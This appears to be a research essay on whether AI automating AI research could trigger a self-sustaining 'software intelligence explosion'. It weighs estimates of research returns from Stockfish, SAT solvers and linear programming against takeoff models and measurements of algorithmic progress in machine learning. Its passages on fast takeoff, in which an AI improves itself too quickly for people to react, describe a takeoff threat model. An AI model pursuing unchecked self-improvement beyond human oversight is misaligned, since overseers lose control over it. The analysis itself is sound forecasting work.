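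Another result in their paper, from machine translation, was the best guide to the following years. The Transformer, the basis of later language models, had matched a system from three years earlier with 61 times less computation, a gain of about fourfold a year. At the time, though, this was one comparison over a short period, while the ImageNet series covered six networks over seven years and was consistent with two decades of data on integer programming.

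## Research returns and the question of self-sustaining software progress

Timeline models such as Cotra's take the rate of algorithmic progress as given. Takeoff models estimate how that rate would change once AI systems could do AI research themselves. Better software would make the AI researchers more productive, and they would write still better software, so progress could keep accelerating even if nobody built another chip. But each improvement might be so much harder to find than the last that progress slows anyway. Forecasters looked for evidence in fields where people had been improving software for years, including chess, SAT solving and linear programming.

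In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) identified "returns on cognitive reinvestment" as the quantity to measure. He illustrated it with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, in which each neutron led to an average of k new ones. While k was below 1, the reaction levelled off. At k = 1.0006, the reaction rate doubled every two minutes until the operators shut the reactor down.

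With low returns, Yudkowsky expected an "intelligence fizzle", in which each further gain takes exponentially more work and self-improvement soon peters out. With moderate returns, AI would speed up economic growth gradually. With high returns, an AI could improve its own software too quickly for anyone to react. He thought the last outcome likely, mainly because intelligence had not seemed to get exponentially harder to improve during human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* had not taken ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*.

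He knew this argument was informal. He proposed that each side write down its position as a curve relating investment to output, then check which curves the historical record ruled out.

### Deriving the threshold

Economists already had a suitable curve. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, use a formula that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

growth rate of A = θ × I^λ ÷ A^β

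Here A is the efficiency of the software, I is the research effort per year and θ is a constant. The exponent β describes how much harder progress becomes as the software improves, and λ describes how much progress speeds up when more people work at the same time. The returns to research, r, are λ ÷ β.

If λ is 1 and the field started with little accumulated research, efficiency is proportional to cumulative research effort raised to the power r. This means r is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative effort doubles. For example, doubling cumulative effort makes the software four times as efficient if r is 2, but only 1.41 times as efficient if r is 0.5.

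Now suppose that AI systems do all the research, on a fixed stock of computers. When their software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers, so research effort per year doubles. But cumulative effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r) for every doubling of efficiency. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before, done by a workforce twice as large:

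time for one doubling ÷ time for the previous doubling = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2

The ratio is exactly 1 when r = 1. Above that threshold each doubling comes sooner than the last, and below it each one takes longer. In these examples the first doubling takes a year:

| | r = 2 | r = 1 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research needed, compared with the previous doubling | 1.41 times | 2 times | 4 times |
| Time needed, compared with the previous doubling | 0.71 times | The same | 2 times |
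| Length of the first four doublings | 12, 8.5, 6 and 4.2 months | 12 months each | 1, 2, 4 and 8 years |
| Time for ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) | 3.3 years | 10 years | 1,023 years |

With r = 2, the formula gives infinite efficiency after 41 months, which is impossible. The model sets no limit on efficiency, but real problems often have one, and multigrid reached it for the Poisson equation.

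### The Stockfish estimate

To estimate r, researchers need a record of both efficiency and effort, and few fields have one. Erdil and colleagues found their best data in the chess engine Stockfish, whose developers have published their test results since 2013.

They measured efficiency by converting the rating gains of successive versions into equivalent gains in computing time, counting about 99 rating points as one doubling. They measured effort by the number of tests completed each day on Fishtest, the network of computers that tries out proposed changes to the engine. With 255 data points on efficiency, they estimated r at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. The estimate is only slightly more than one standard error below the threshold.

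Being slightly below the threshold makes little difference at first. If λ is not 1, the ratio between successive doubling times is 2^(β − λ). Erdil and colleagues estimated λ at 0.39 and β at 0.48, so each doubling would take about 6% longer than the one before. A thousandfold gain would then take about 13 times as long as the first doubling, compared with 10 times at the threshold.

A quicker method is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of effort. Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year and the number of tests by 23%, which gives an r of 2.4, almost three times the fitted value. The shortcut works when both have grown exponentially for a long time, but it can fail badly for a young project. If a team runs the same number of tests every year, the growth rate of its effort is zero and the shortcut gives an infinite r, even though its cumulative effort keeps rising.

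The result also depends on how many rating points count as a doubling. In this model r is inversely proportional to that number, so at 82 points instead of 99 it would be exactly 1. Hippke's experiment suggests that the number should be higher than 99, which would lower r. The 631 points between Stockfish 3 and Stockfish 13 in the developers' own tests amount to a gain of about 80-fold under the conversion that Erdil and colleagues used, but Hippke found that the old version needed only about 32 times as much computation to match the new one. If his figure, which comes from very short games, is right for the whole period, r falls to about 0.65.

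As a measure of effort, the number of tests also leaves out research on neural networks done elsewhere, although Stockfish's largest jump, in 2020, came from adding a neural network. Erdil and colleagues also warn that cause and effect may run both ways, because volunteers may contribute more when the project looks promising. They found statistically significant evidence that testing speeds up progress (p = 0.004), but thought a different model could overturn this result.

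### SAT solving and linear programming

For the other fields, Erdil and colleagues measured effort by the number of different authors who had published on the subject, according to OpenAlex, a database of academic work. They had only one average rate of progress for each field, which is not enough to fit the formula, so they used Bayesian inference. This method starts with a range of plausible values and narrows it to fit the evidence. Their starting range for r was centred on 1 and ran from 0.03 to 38.

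| Field | Measure of effort | r from dividing growth rates | r from the full model | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | Tests per day | 2.4 | 0.83 | Standard error 0.15 |
| SAT solvers | Authors | 4.17 | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming | Authors | 1.51 | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |
| Computer vision | Authors | 1.45 | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | Authors | 1.66 | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |

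(The ranges are 90% intervals. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error, and the figure measures how much experience it needs.)

SAT solving is the only field whose whole interval lies above 1, but its rate of progress was inferred. Erdil and colleagues assumed that solvers double in speed every two years, based on Moore's law and the conclusion of Fichte and his co-authors that algorithms contributed at least as much as hardware. Fichte and his co-authors reached that conclusion by counting solved instances, not by measuring speed.

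Slower progress would make r much lower. The published figures imply that the number of SAT authors grew by about 8% a year, and dividing growth rates gives an r of 4.17. In the competition data that Grace analyzed, solving times fell by 19% a year, which would reduce r to about 2.5. The 5–15% in her summary would give an r between 0.6 and 2.

The rate for linear programming comes from a measurement, the ninefold gain that Koch and colleagues found over about two decades, but it covers a slow period. Between 1988 and 2004, linear programming software improved by 66% a year. If the number of authors grew as fast then as it did later, dividing the growth rates would give an r of about 7. The formula assumes that r stays constant, but a field's returns can evidently differ greatly from one period to the next.

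The number of authors is a particularly poor measure of effort here. Many people who publish on linear programming apply it to transport or energy and never try to make solvers faster. Much of the measured progress came from a few companies that don't disclose everything they do. The true r is higher than estimated if the teams that improved the solvers grew more slowly than the number of authors, and lower if they grew faster.

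Epoch AI summarized this work in *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, giving the most weight to Stockfish because it had the best data. Epoch considered returns above 1 very plausible for software but did not consider the evidence strong. Estimates for the US economy as a whole are much lower, between 0.25 and 0.32.

### How takeoff models used the estimates

Tom Davidson's 2023 compute-centric takeoff model treated a "software-only singularity" as one possible outcome. According to Erdil and colleagues, he estimated returns by dividing growth rates. For Stockfish, this shortcut gave almost three times their fitted value.

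By 2025 machine learning had largely replaced the classical fields as a source of data. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a Forethought report, Eth and Davidson (2025) compared rates of efficiency gain in image recognition, translation, game playing, language models and algorithms in general. They gave language models the most weight and estimated that efficiency doubled about every six months. For algorithms in general, they used Sherry and Thompson's survey as an outside check on whether such rates were surprising, and to consider what might happen if AI moved to a completely different kind of software.

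Eth and Davidson concluded that AI software was probably improving faster than the number of researchers was growing, which in their model means that r is above 1. They also expected a large initial speedup whatever the value of r. The computers needed to train a leading AI system in 2025 could probably have run hundreds of thousands of copies of it afterwards. Eth and Davidson thought that by the time AI could do all AI research, the copies would soon be equivalent to millions of top researchers, and suggested that efficiency might then double every month or two. Whether progress accelerated further or faded would depend on r.

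The Stockfish data are a reason for caution about the initial speedup. With λ at 0.39, a thousand times as much effort makes progress only 15 times faster, because people working at the same time duplicate or wait for each other's work. Even that figure is an extrapolation far beyond the data, since the number of tests never grew anywhere near a thousandfold.

Most measurements of machine learning progress cover the computation needed to train a model, but the feedback loop depends on how many AI researchers a given computer can run. Eth and Davidson explain that halving a language model's size without loss of performance halves the computation needed to run it, but cuts the computation needed to train it to a quarter because the smaller model also needs less data. If all progress were of this kind, efficiency in running models would double only half as often as efficiency in training them,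 and an r of 1.44, the estimate for computer vision, would become 0.72. Other improvements, such as storing a model's numbers with less precision, mainly reduce the computation needed to run it, so Eth and Davidson expected the two rates to be roughly similar overall.

In AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, defined a series of milestones in AI ability. The group estimated how long people would take to get from each milestone to the next by improving software alone, and how much AI systems at each milestone would speed up the work. A step that would take people ten years takes six months if AI makes research 20 times faster. This method needs no estimate of r from chess or SAT solving, but the milestones and speedups are hard to check against past data. In December 2025 the group added a notice that the forecast relied substantially on intuitive judgment,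 which it considered unavoidable because there was too little evidence to extrapolate from.

A commenter on *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a paper from Forethought, made a similar complaint. Half the inputs to one of the paper's estimates were guesses from five employees of AI laboratories, and the commenter worried that readers would mistake the formal presentation for evidence.

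### Whether researchers would run out of computing power

All these models can fail if research depends on experiments as well as thinking. AI researchers need computers to test their ideas, and if the stock of computers is fixed, more researchers would have to share the same capacity.

The Stockfish estimate, the best of the classical ones, shows the difficulty. It measures effort by the number of tests, which are experiments. A better engine doesn't reduce the computing time a test takes, because the games have fixed time limits. If tests drive Stockfish's progress, a more efficient engine on the same computers would not lead to more research, and the feedback loop would not start, whatever the value of r.

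The estimate for SAT solvers credits authors with progress that may have depended on faster computers. Suppose that computing power and researchers contribute equally, so that research input is the square root of their product. If computers doubled in speed every two years and the number of authors grew by 8% a year, research input grew by about 21% a year on a logarithmic scale, compared with 35% for solver efficiency. That gives an r of 1.6 if both inputs keep growing. If computing power is fixed, doubling the number of researchers raises research input by only half a doubling, and r falls to 0.8, which would put the field with the highest estimate below the threshold.

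The same correction matters for AI laboratories. An automatically generated summary of *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives growth rates, on a logarithmic scale, of about 1.1 for software efficiency, 0.85 for research staff and 1.3 for computing power. If staff are credited with all the progress, r is 1.3. If computing power accounts for two-thirds of research input, the returns to staff alone are about a third of that, well below 1.

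These calculations still allow enough researchers to make up for a shortage of computers. If they can do so only to a limited extent, there is a ceiling on research output. In *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function*, Growiec, McAdam and Mućk (2023) estimated the elasticity of substitution between US researchers and their equipment, which measures how easily one can replace the other, at 0.7 to 0.8 for 1968 to 2019. Any value below 1 means that neither can fully make up for a lack of the other. If both matter equally at the start and the equipment stays fixed, an elasticity of 0.75 limits annual research output to eight times its starting level, however many researchers are added. The limit is about 5 times at 0.7 and 16 times at 0.8.

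An eightfold increase would still be dramatic, but it could not keep accelerating. It is also uncertain how well the result applies to AI. Growiec and colleagues measured research output by patent applications, which can change with patent law as well as with the number of ideas, and their measure of equipment includes everything from laboratories to machine tools.

Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms have also reduced the computation that experiments need. If training a model to a given standard takes half as much computation, the same computers can run twice as many experiments at that standard. They accept that limited computing power and training runs that can last months would slow progress, but they think the runs could become shorter too. Epoch AI doubts that software progress would necessarily reduce the computation that experiments need. A chess engine has to play its test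 games at full length, and AI researchers may have to test ideas on the largest models they can train.

The evidence on AI innovations partly supports both sides. Peter Barnett found that many of them needed little computation, which suggests that researchers could still develop many ideas with a fixed stock of computers. But small experiments can easily miss or underestimate the gains that depend on scale, which Gundlach and colleagues found to matter most.

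Yudkowsky considered a version of this problem in 2013. He wrote that thinking twice as fast would help mathematicians a great deal, but would mostly make astronomers more frustrated about waiting for telescopes. He noted that most laboratories close overnight, which suggests that their researchers' time is scarcer than their equipment. By that test, AI research looks more like astronomy, because AI companies keep their processors running day and night.

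*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* proposes, among other things, giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and measuring their progress. This would avoid the main weakness of the historical data, in which the number of researchers and the power of their computers grew together. Yudkowsky wanted to know how valuable smarter researchers are to an AI project compared with a thousand times as much computing power, but he did not expect to find strong data. The experiment would also address that question.

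## Whether these cases are a good guide to efficiency gains in machine learning

Forecasters who cited solvers and chess programs were using them as a reference class, a set of past cases that seem similar enough to a new case to predict it. Written out, the argument has three steps:

1. In many different fields of computing, algorithms improved about as fast as hardware.
2. Machine learning is another field of the same kind.
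3. Its algorithms should therefore also improve about as fast as hardware.

The conclusion implies that if hardware doubles in speed every two years, the computation needed for a given result should also halve about every two years, and algorithms should account for about half of total progress on a logarithmic scale. One of these predictions can hold without the other. For example, linear programming software improved much more slowly after 2004, but its share of total progress stayed near half because hardware had slowed too.

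The first premise is roughly true of large problems that specialists have worked on for decades, though individual studies vary. For example, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, cite a chess study by Tom Adamczewski that found hardware about twice as important as software. The pace of improvement varies much more than the balance between hardware and software. Halving times in the classical fields range from 13 months to about six years, so the premise supports only a very loose prediction of how fast another field will improve.

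### Where machine learning resembles the older fields

Computer scientists compare sorting methods by the work each needs to sort the same list. OpenAI, in its summary of Hernandez and Brown's ImageNet study, argues that researchers can compare machine learning methods the same way by holding performance constant. Measuring how much computation it takes to train a network to AlexNet's accuracy is then much like measuring how long it takes to solve an old linear program, because the problem stays fixed in both cases.

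Machine learning has an equivalent of running new software on an old machine. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy took a network that LeCun's team had built in 1989 to read handwritten digits and added modern techniques, without using more data or computation. Erdil and Besiroglu report that this cut the network's error rate by more than half. But a miniature Vision Transformer, a much newer design, did badly with so little computation. The newest SAT champion had a similar problem on the 1999 computer.

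Progress in machine learning also comes from a mixture of rare large ideas and steady tuning. Gundlach and colleagues removed innovations from a small Transformer one at a time and measured how much more computation it then needed. Most saved less than a third of the computation, and a few saved about half. The switch from older networks to the Transformer mattered far more, as clause learning did in SAT and the number field sieve did in factoring.

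The gains from the innovations also overlapped, as the gains from new features do in optimization software. Multiplied together, the separate gains come to a 21.7-fold improvement over the older type of network, but the innovations combined gave only a 7.9-fold improvement.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A linear program has a best value, and a solver either finds it or doesn't. A neural network has a degree of ability, so researchers have to choose a score for old and new networks to match. Erdil and Besiroglu show how much this choice matters by estimating halving times for several levels of accuracy on ImageNet:

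| Accuracy to match | Halving time |
|---|---|
| 60% | 7.7 months |
| 70% | 7.5 months |
| 80% | 6.7 months |
| 84% | 5.4 months |
| 88% | 0.7 months |

The last figure implies that algorithms became about 250,000 times more efficient every year. It is so high because early networks might have needed almost unlimited computation to reach 88%. Unfinished runs cause the same problem in integer programming, but researchers there can report them separately. In machine learning, forecasters are most interested in the scores that old methods could hardly reach.

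Machine learning also differs from these cases in the role of data. A better solver is given the same problem as the old one, whereas a better language model has usually been trained on better text, and most studies count the resulting gain as algorithmic. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that data accounts for most of what is measured as algorithmic progress. Epoch AI finds this plausible, partly because the algorithms have changed too little to explain the gains. A tenfold gain each year would amount to a millionfold gain over the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, yet the two models have fairly similar designs.

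*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, by Dwarkesh Patel and a co-author, compares two sets of changes. One set took the model from GPT-2's design to OLMo-2's, with better optimizers and many smaller improvements. The other replaced a 2019 collection of web pages linked from Reddit with a far larger modern collection filtered by a trained classifier. The better data contributed more, but Patel and his co-author call it naive to conclude that the work on models mattered little.

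Some better data comes from a larger model. In distillation, developers train a small model on a large one's outputs. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the performance of the language model BERT and took 3% as much computation to train. Most estimates count only the small model's training, although developers had to train the large one first. Distillation therefore means that reproducing an existing ability takes much less computation, but it doesn't reduce the computation needed to train the first model with that ability. Among the classical cases, only recent chess engines do something similar, since Stockfish's network learned from positions that a larger network had scored.

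Machine learning also uses computation both to train a model and to run it, while a conventional solver only has to be run. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* discusses three estimates for language models, all with halving times of six to eight months. Two concern training and the third concerns running, where the post attributes most of the gain to distillation, so the third does not directly confirm the other two. A technique can also reduce the computation needed for training while increasing the computation needed for running. Epoch AI cites an estimate that early reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, did as well on some tests as if they had been trained with about ten times as much computation. But they used much more computation to produce each answer.

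The most serious difference is that forecasters need to know how much computation it will take to produce an ability that no system has yet, whereas every fixed-problem measurement starts from a result that somebody has already achieved. The classical studies avoided this difficulty only because they weren't trying to predict when a new kind of problem would become solvable.

### How Erdil and Besiroglu split the credit

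Erdil and Besiroglu extended a collection of 124 image recognition models and used each model's published accuracy instead of retraining it. They assumed that accuracy depends on effective compute and effective data. For compute, they used this formula:

effective compute (as a logarithm) = a + b × (year − 2012) + c × log(computation)

The fitted values of b and c are 0.159 and 0.154, and their ratio implies that one year of better algorithms had the same effect as multiplying computation by about 2.8. When Erdil and Besiroglu repeated the fit on resampled data, the average halving time was nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months.

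To divide the credit for the improvement from an older model to a newer one, they changed the year, the computation and the data one at a time from the old model's values to the new one's. The result depends on the order of the changes, so they used Shapley values, which average over all six possible orders.

| Comparison | Algorithms | Computation | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet to ResNeXt-101 | 71% | 29% | – |
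| ResNeXt-101 to BiT-L | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| AlexNet to ViT-e | 42% | 44% | 15% |

Erdil and Besiroglu concluded that algorithms and computation had contributed roughly equally. They saw this as agreeing with the classical studies, but the agreement is weaker than it looks. Their percentages are shares of a gain in accuracy and, like the shares of newly solved SAT instances, don't directly measure a speedup. Their "computation" also includes all the computing used for training, including the effect of buying more chips, while most classical studies measured only how much faster a machine had become.

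The method also works by subtraction and has the same weakness as Grace's estimates for chess. It credits algorithms with any improvement over time that more computation and data can't explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares such estimates to the way economists measure productivity, as the part of growth that labour and capital don't explain.

### Language models and the scale of the measurement

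In 2024, Ho and colleagues applied a similar method to over 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. The tests measured how well each model predicted the words in two standard collections of text. The computation needed for a given score halved about every eight months, an efficiency gain of 2.8 times a year and about 22,000 times in total. The study covered only pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a large body of text.

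The result is less certain than it first appeared. Using updated data, Epoch AI gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 64 times a year. The statistical model also assumed that all laboratories had equally good software at any given time. Parker Whitfill pointed out that this could bias the result in either direction, for example if laboratories with more computing power also had better algorithms. He argued that the true growth rate might be as little as a ninth of the estimate. In that case the halving time would be about six years, as slow as linear programming's in the 2000s and 2010s.

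Ho and colleagues also tried versions of their model in which newer algorithms benefited more from scale, but they found little sign of this in the data and left it out of their main results. Gundlach and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion by experiment. They trained networks with between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters and measured how quickly each design improved with more computation. The Transformer's advantage over the older LSTM grew steadily with scale, while most later refinements helped by about the same factor at every size tested.

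They then extended the curves to 1.3 × 10²² operations, their figure for a typical notable model of 2023:

| Change | Estimated gain |
|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer | 352 times |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7 times |
| All other changes included | 2.6 times |
| Total | About 3,360 times |

The second row refers to a correction. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and his colleagues recommended that developers with more computation mostly build larger models. Two years later, researchers at DeepMind found that training data should grow just as fast as the model. The mistake wasted little computation in small training runs but more in large ones.

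The total is 6.5 times smaller than the 2024 estimate, and Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data or innovations they did not include could explain the gap. The total is also sensitive to small changes in the fitted curves, and it was 6,930 in an earlier version of the paper. Their yearly rate is 2.1 times, against 2.8 in the 2024 study, but the rates and totals imply that the two studies cover slightly different periods. Over the same eleven years, the 2024 study's 22,000-fold gain would be about 2.5 times a year.

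For training runs of only 10¹⁶ operations, Gundlach and colleagues put the total gain from algorithms at about 20 times. Hardware that doubles in speed every two years becomes 32 times faster in a decade. Algorithms' share of progress at this small scale was therefore about 46%, which is typical of the classical fields. The enormous gains appear only in large training runs. Gains in factoring and in solving the Poisson equation also depend on problem size, but researchers can calculate that dependence from a formula instead of extrapolating from small experiments.

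The rate also depends on the older method chosen for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger models with a mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the network works on each word. These models become 63% more efficient every year relative to an LSTM, but they stay about twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer, so the growth rate relative to the Transformer is zero. The gain over the LSTM keeps growing as the models get larger, even if nobody invents anything during the period.

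### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Older tests can't track the progress of language models for long, because newer models soon score close to 100%. To address this, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. Many models had been scored on several of the same tests, so the researchers could estimate each model's ability and each test's difficulty on a common scale.

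They then estimated how much ability extra computation adds when the algorithms stay the same, using three families of Llama models from Meta, each with four models of different sizes that Meta had trained in the same way. On average, ability rose by 0.168 for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of computation. Among the leading models, the part of ability that computation did not explain rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing the second number by the first gives 1.77, and e^1.77 is about 6, so the computation needed for a given ability fell roughly sixfold a year.

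This estimate depends heavily on which Llama family supplies the first number. The original Llama models give a fivefold gain per year, Llama 2 a fourfold gain and Llama 3.1 a twentyfold gain, and the combined uncertainty range is 1 to 50 times per year. The method also assumes that algorithms help equally at every scale, because there was too little data to test this. Leaving out distilled models removed one source of exaggeration.

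MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives an even higher estimate. It follows the models that reached each level of ability with the least computation between 2023 and 2025, and finds that efficiency grew 16- to 60-fold a year. A commenter objected that the result came mainly from a few models, such as Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers had used a great deal of computation to make up for inefficient algorithms, so later models could easily match them with less. The estimate may still be a good guide to how quickly competitors catch up, but it is a much weaker guide to how quickly the leading laboratories improve.

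Epoch AI's best guess of ten times a year, which includes training after pre-training, lies between these two estimates. Epoch AI also cites a simpler comparison, in which OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much computation to train as GPT-3 but did much better on a broad test of knowledge. This suggests a smaller gain of 2 to 5 times a year.

Companies could produce better figures from their own records. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, guesses that they compare the computation used for each new model with what the previous year's algorithms would have needed to match it. In his invented example, a company trains a model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations that would have taken 10²⁶ with the previous year's algorithms, a 3.3-fold gain. At the previous year's scale of 10²⁵ operations, the gain from the new algorithms would have been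 2.5-fold. The difference is modest because computation only tripled between the two models. A comparison over ten years, like the one with LSTMs, covers far more growth in computation, so it can exaggerate the gain much more.

### What Anthropic disclosed in December 2026

Kaplan (2026) wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also disclosed that the company had trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that were the most capable available. Outside estimates of the operations used had typically been too high, so studies that relied on them may have credited computation with gains that came from algorithms.

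Pre-training measurements can miss much of the progress in language models. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after pre-training, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of ability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than the company's reasoning model o3, but scored 137 against o3's 149. Much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning after pre-training, which the 2024 study of language models excluded.

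*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) notes that the limit of 10²⁶ operations includes this later training. A reply to the post points out that the disclosure covers "most" models, so the largest ones may have used more. Anthropic also may not be typical. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the company believes it trains models more efficiently than its competitors.

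Kaplan's statement is strong evidence about the direction of progress, since he has access to figures that outside researchers have to guess. But a ceiling on computation is not enough to calculate a halving time. Kaplan also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Developers use a great deal of it on experiments outside the final training run, much like the test games used to develop Stockfish.

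### The two predictions against the record

The table sets the halving times side by side. Each row contains two separate results, listed from fastest to slowest.

| Classical field | Halving time | Machine learning | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integer programming, chained tests | 13 months | Epoch AI's best guess, 2026 | 3.6 months |
| Linear programming, 1988–2004 | 16 months | Language models, 2025 estimate | 4.6 months |
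| Stockfish, 2013–2021 | 19 months | Language models, 2024 estimate | 8 months |
| SAT, 2007–2011 | 3.3 years | Image recognition, 2022 estimate | 9 months |
| Integer programming, 2001–2020 | 3.5 years | Language models, reconstructed at 2023 scale | 11 months |
| Factoring, 1999–2020 | 3.5–5.5 years | Image recognition at AlexNet's level | 16 months |
| Linear programming, 2001–2020 | 6 years | Language models, small training runs | 2.5 years |

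The prediction about pace failed. All the estimates for large language models are faster than the fastest classical result, and the recent ones are several times faster than the predicted two years. The uncertainty ranges overlap with the classical figures at the slow end, but so many central estimates are unlikely to all be too fast by such a large factor. The classical range fits only small training runs and an easy target, AlexNet's accuracy. These are also the cases most like the classical tests, which used problems of a fixed and fairly modest size.

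Part of the difference probably comes from effort. Judging by the estimates of research returns, the staff of AI laboratories more than doubled each year, while the number of people publishing on SAT grew far more slowly. Machine learning may therefore have progressed faster without being any easier to improve. A reference class of yearly rates could not have predicted this, because it contains no information about how many people will join a field.

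The prediction about balance depends on what counts as hardware. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation used to train notable models grew 4.1 times a year. Moore's law, taken as a doubling every two years, gives growth of only 1.4 times a year. On a logarithmic scale, better hardware at that rate explains a quarter of the growth in computation. The other three-quarters came from larger budgets, which paid for more chips and longer training runs. The classical studies mostly compared one machine with another, so they had no equivalent of this growth in spending.

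The next table calculates the algorithmic share both ways, assuming that the 4.1-fold trend applies to every estimate.

| Estimate | Yearly gain from algorithms | Share compared with Moore's law | Share compared with all training computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, language models | 2.1 times | 68% | 34% |
| Erdil and Besiroglu, image recognition | 2.5 times | 73% | 39% |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2.8 times | 75% | 42% |
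| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6 times | 84% | 56% |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10 times | 87% | 62% |

The prediction that algorithms would contribute about as much as computation fails with the baseline that the classical studies used, because algorithms then contributed well over half in every case. It is roughly right if the baseline is all training computation, which puts the algorithms' share between a third and just over 60%, much like the classical record. But it holds there only because investors spent enough to make computation grow much faster than Moore's law.

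If the largest algorithmic gains grow with the size of the training run, spending more on computation also raises measured algorithmic progress, so the two would tend to rise together. Hanson suggested something similar for the older fields. If this link holds in machine learning, algorithmic progress should slow when computing budgets stop growing, as Gundlach and colleagues warn. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes an extreme version in which better algorithms add nothing until there is enough computation to use them.

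The newest evidence suggests otherwise. In 2026, Epoch AI observed that models had improved over the previous year with little growth in training computation, and thought better data was a more likely explanation than algorithms that depend on scale. Anthropic's disclosure is consistent with this, since some of its models advanced the frontier with less computation than outsiders had assumed. If such gains continue while training runs stay about the same size, algorithms will account for nearly all of the progress, and the even split will be a poor guide to machine learning whichever baseline is used.
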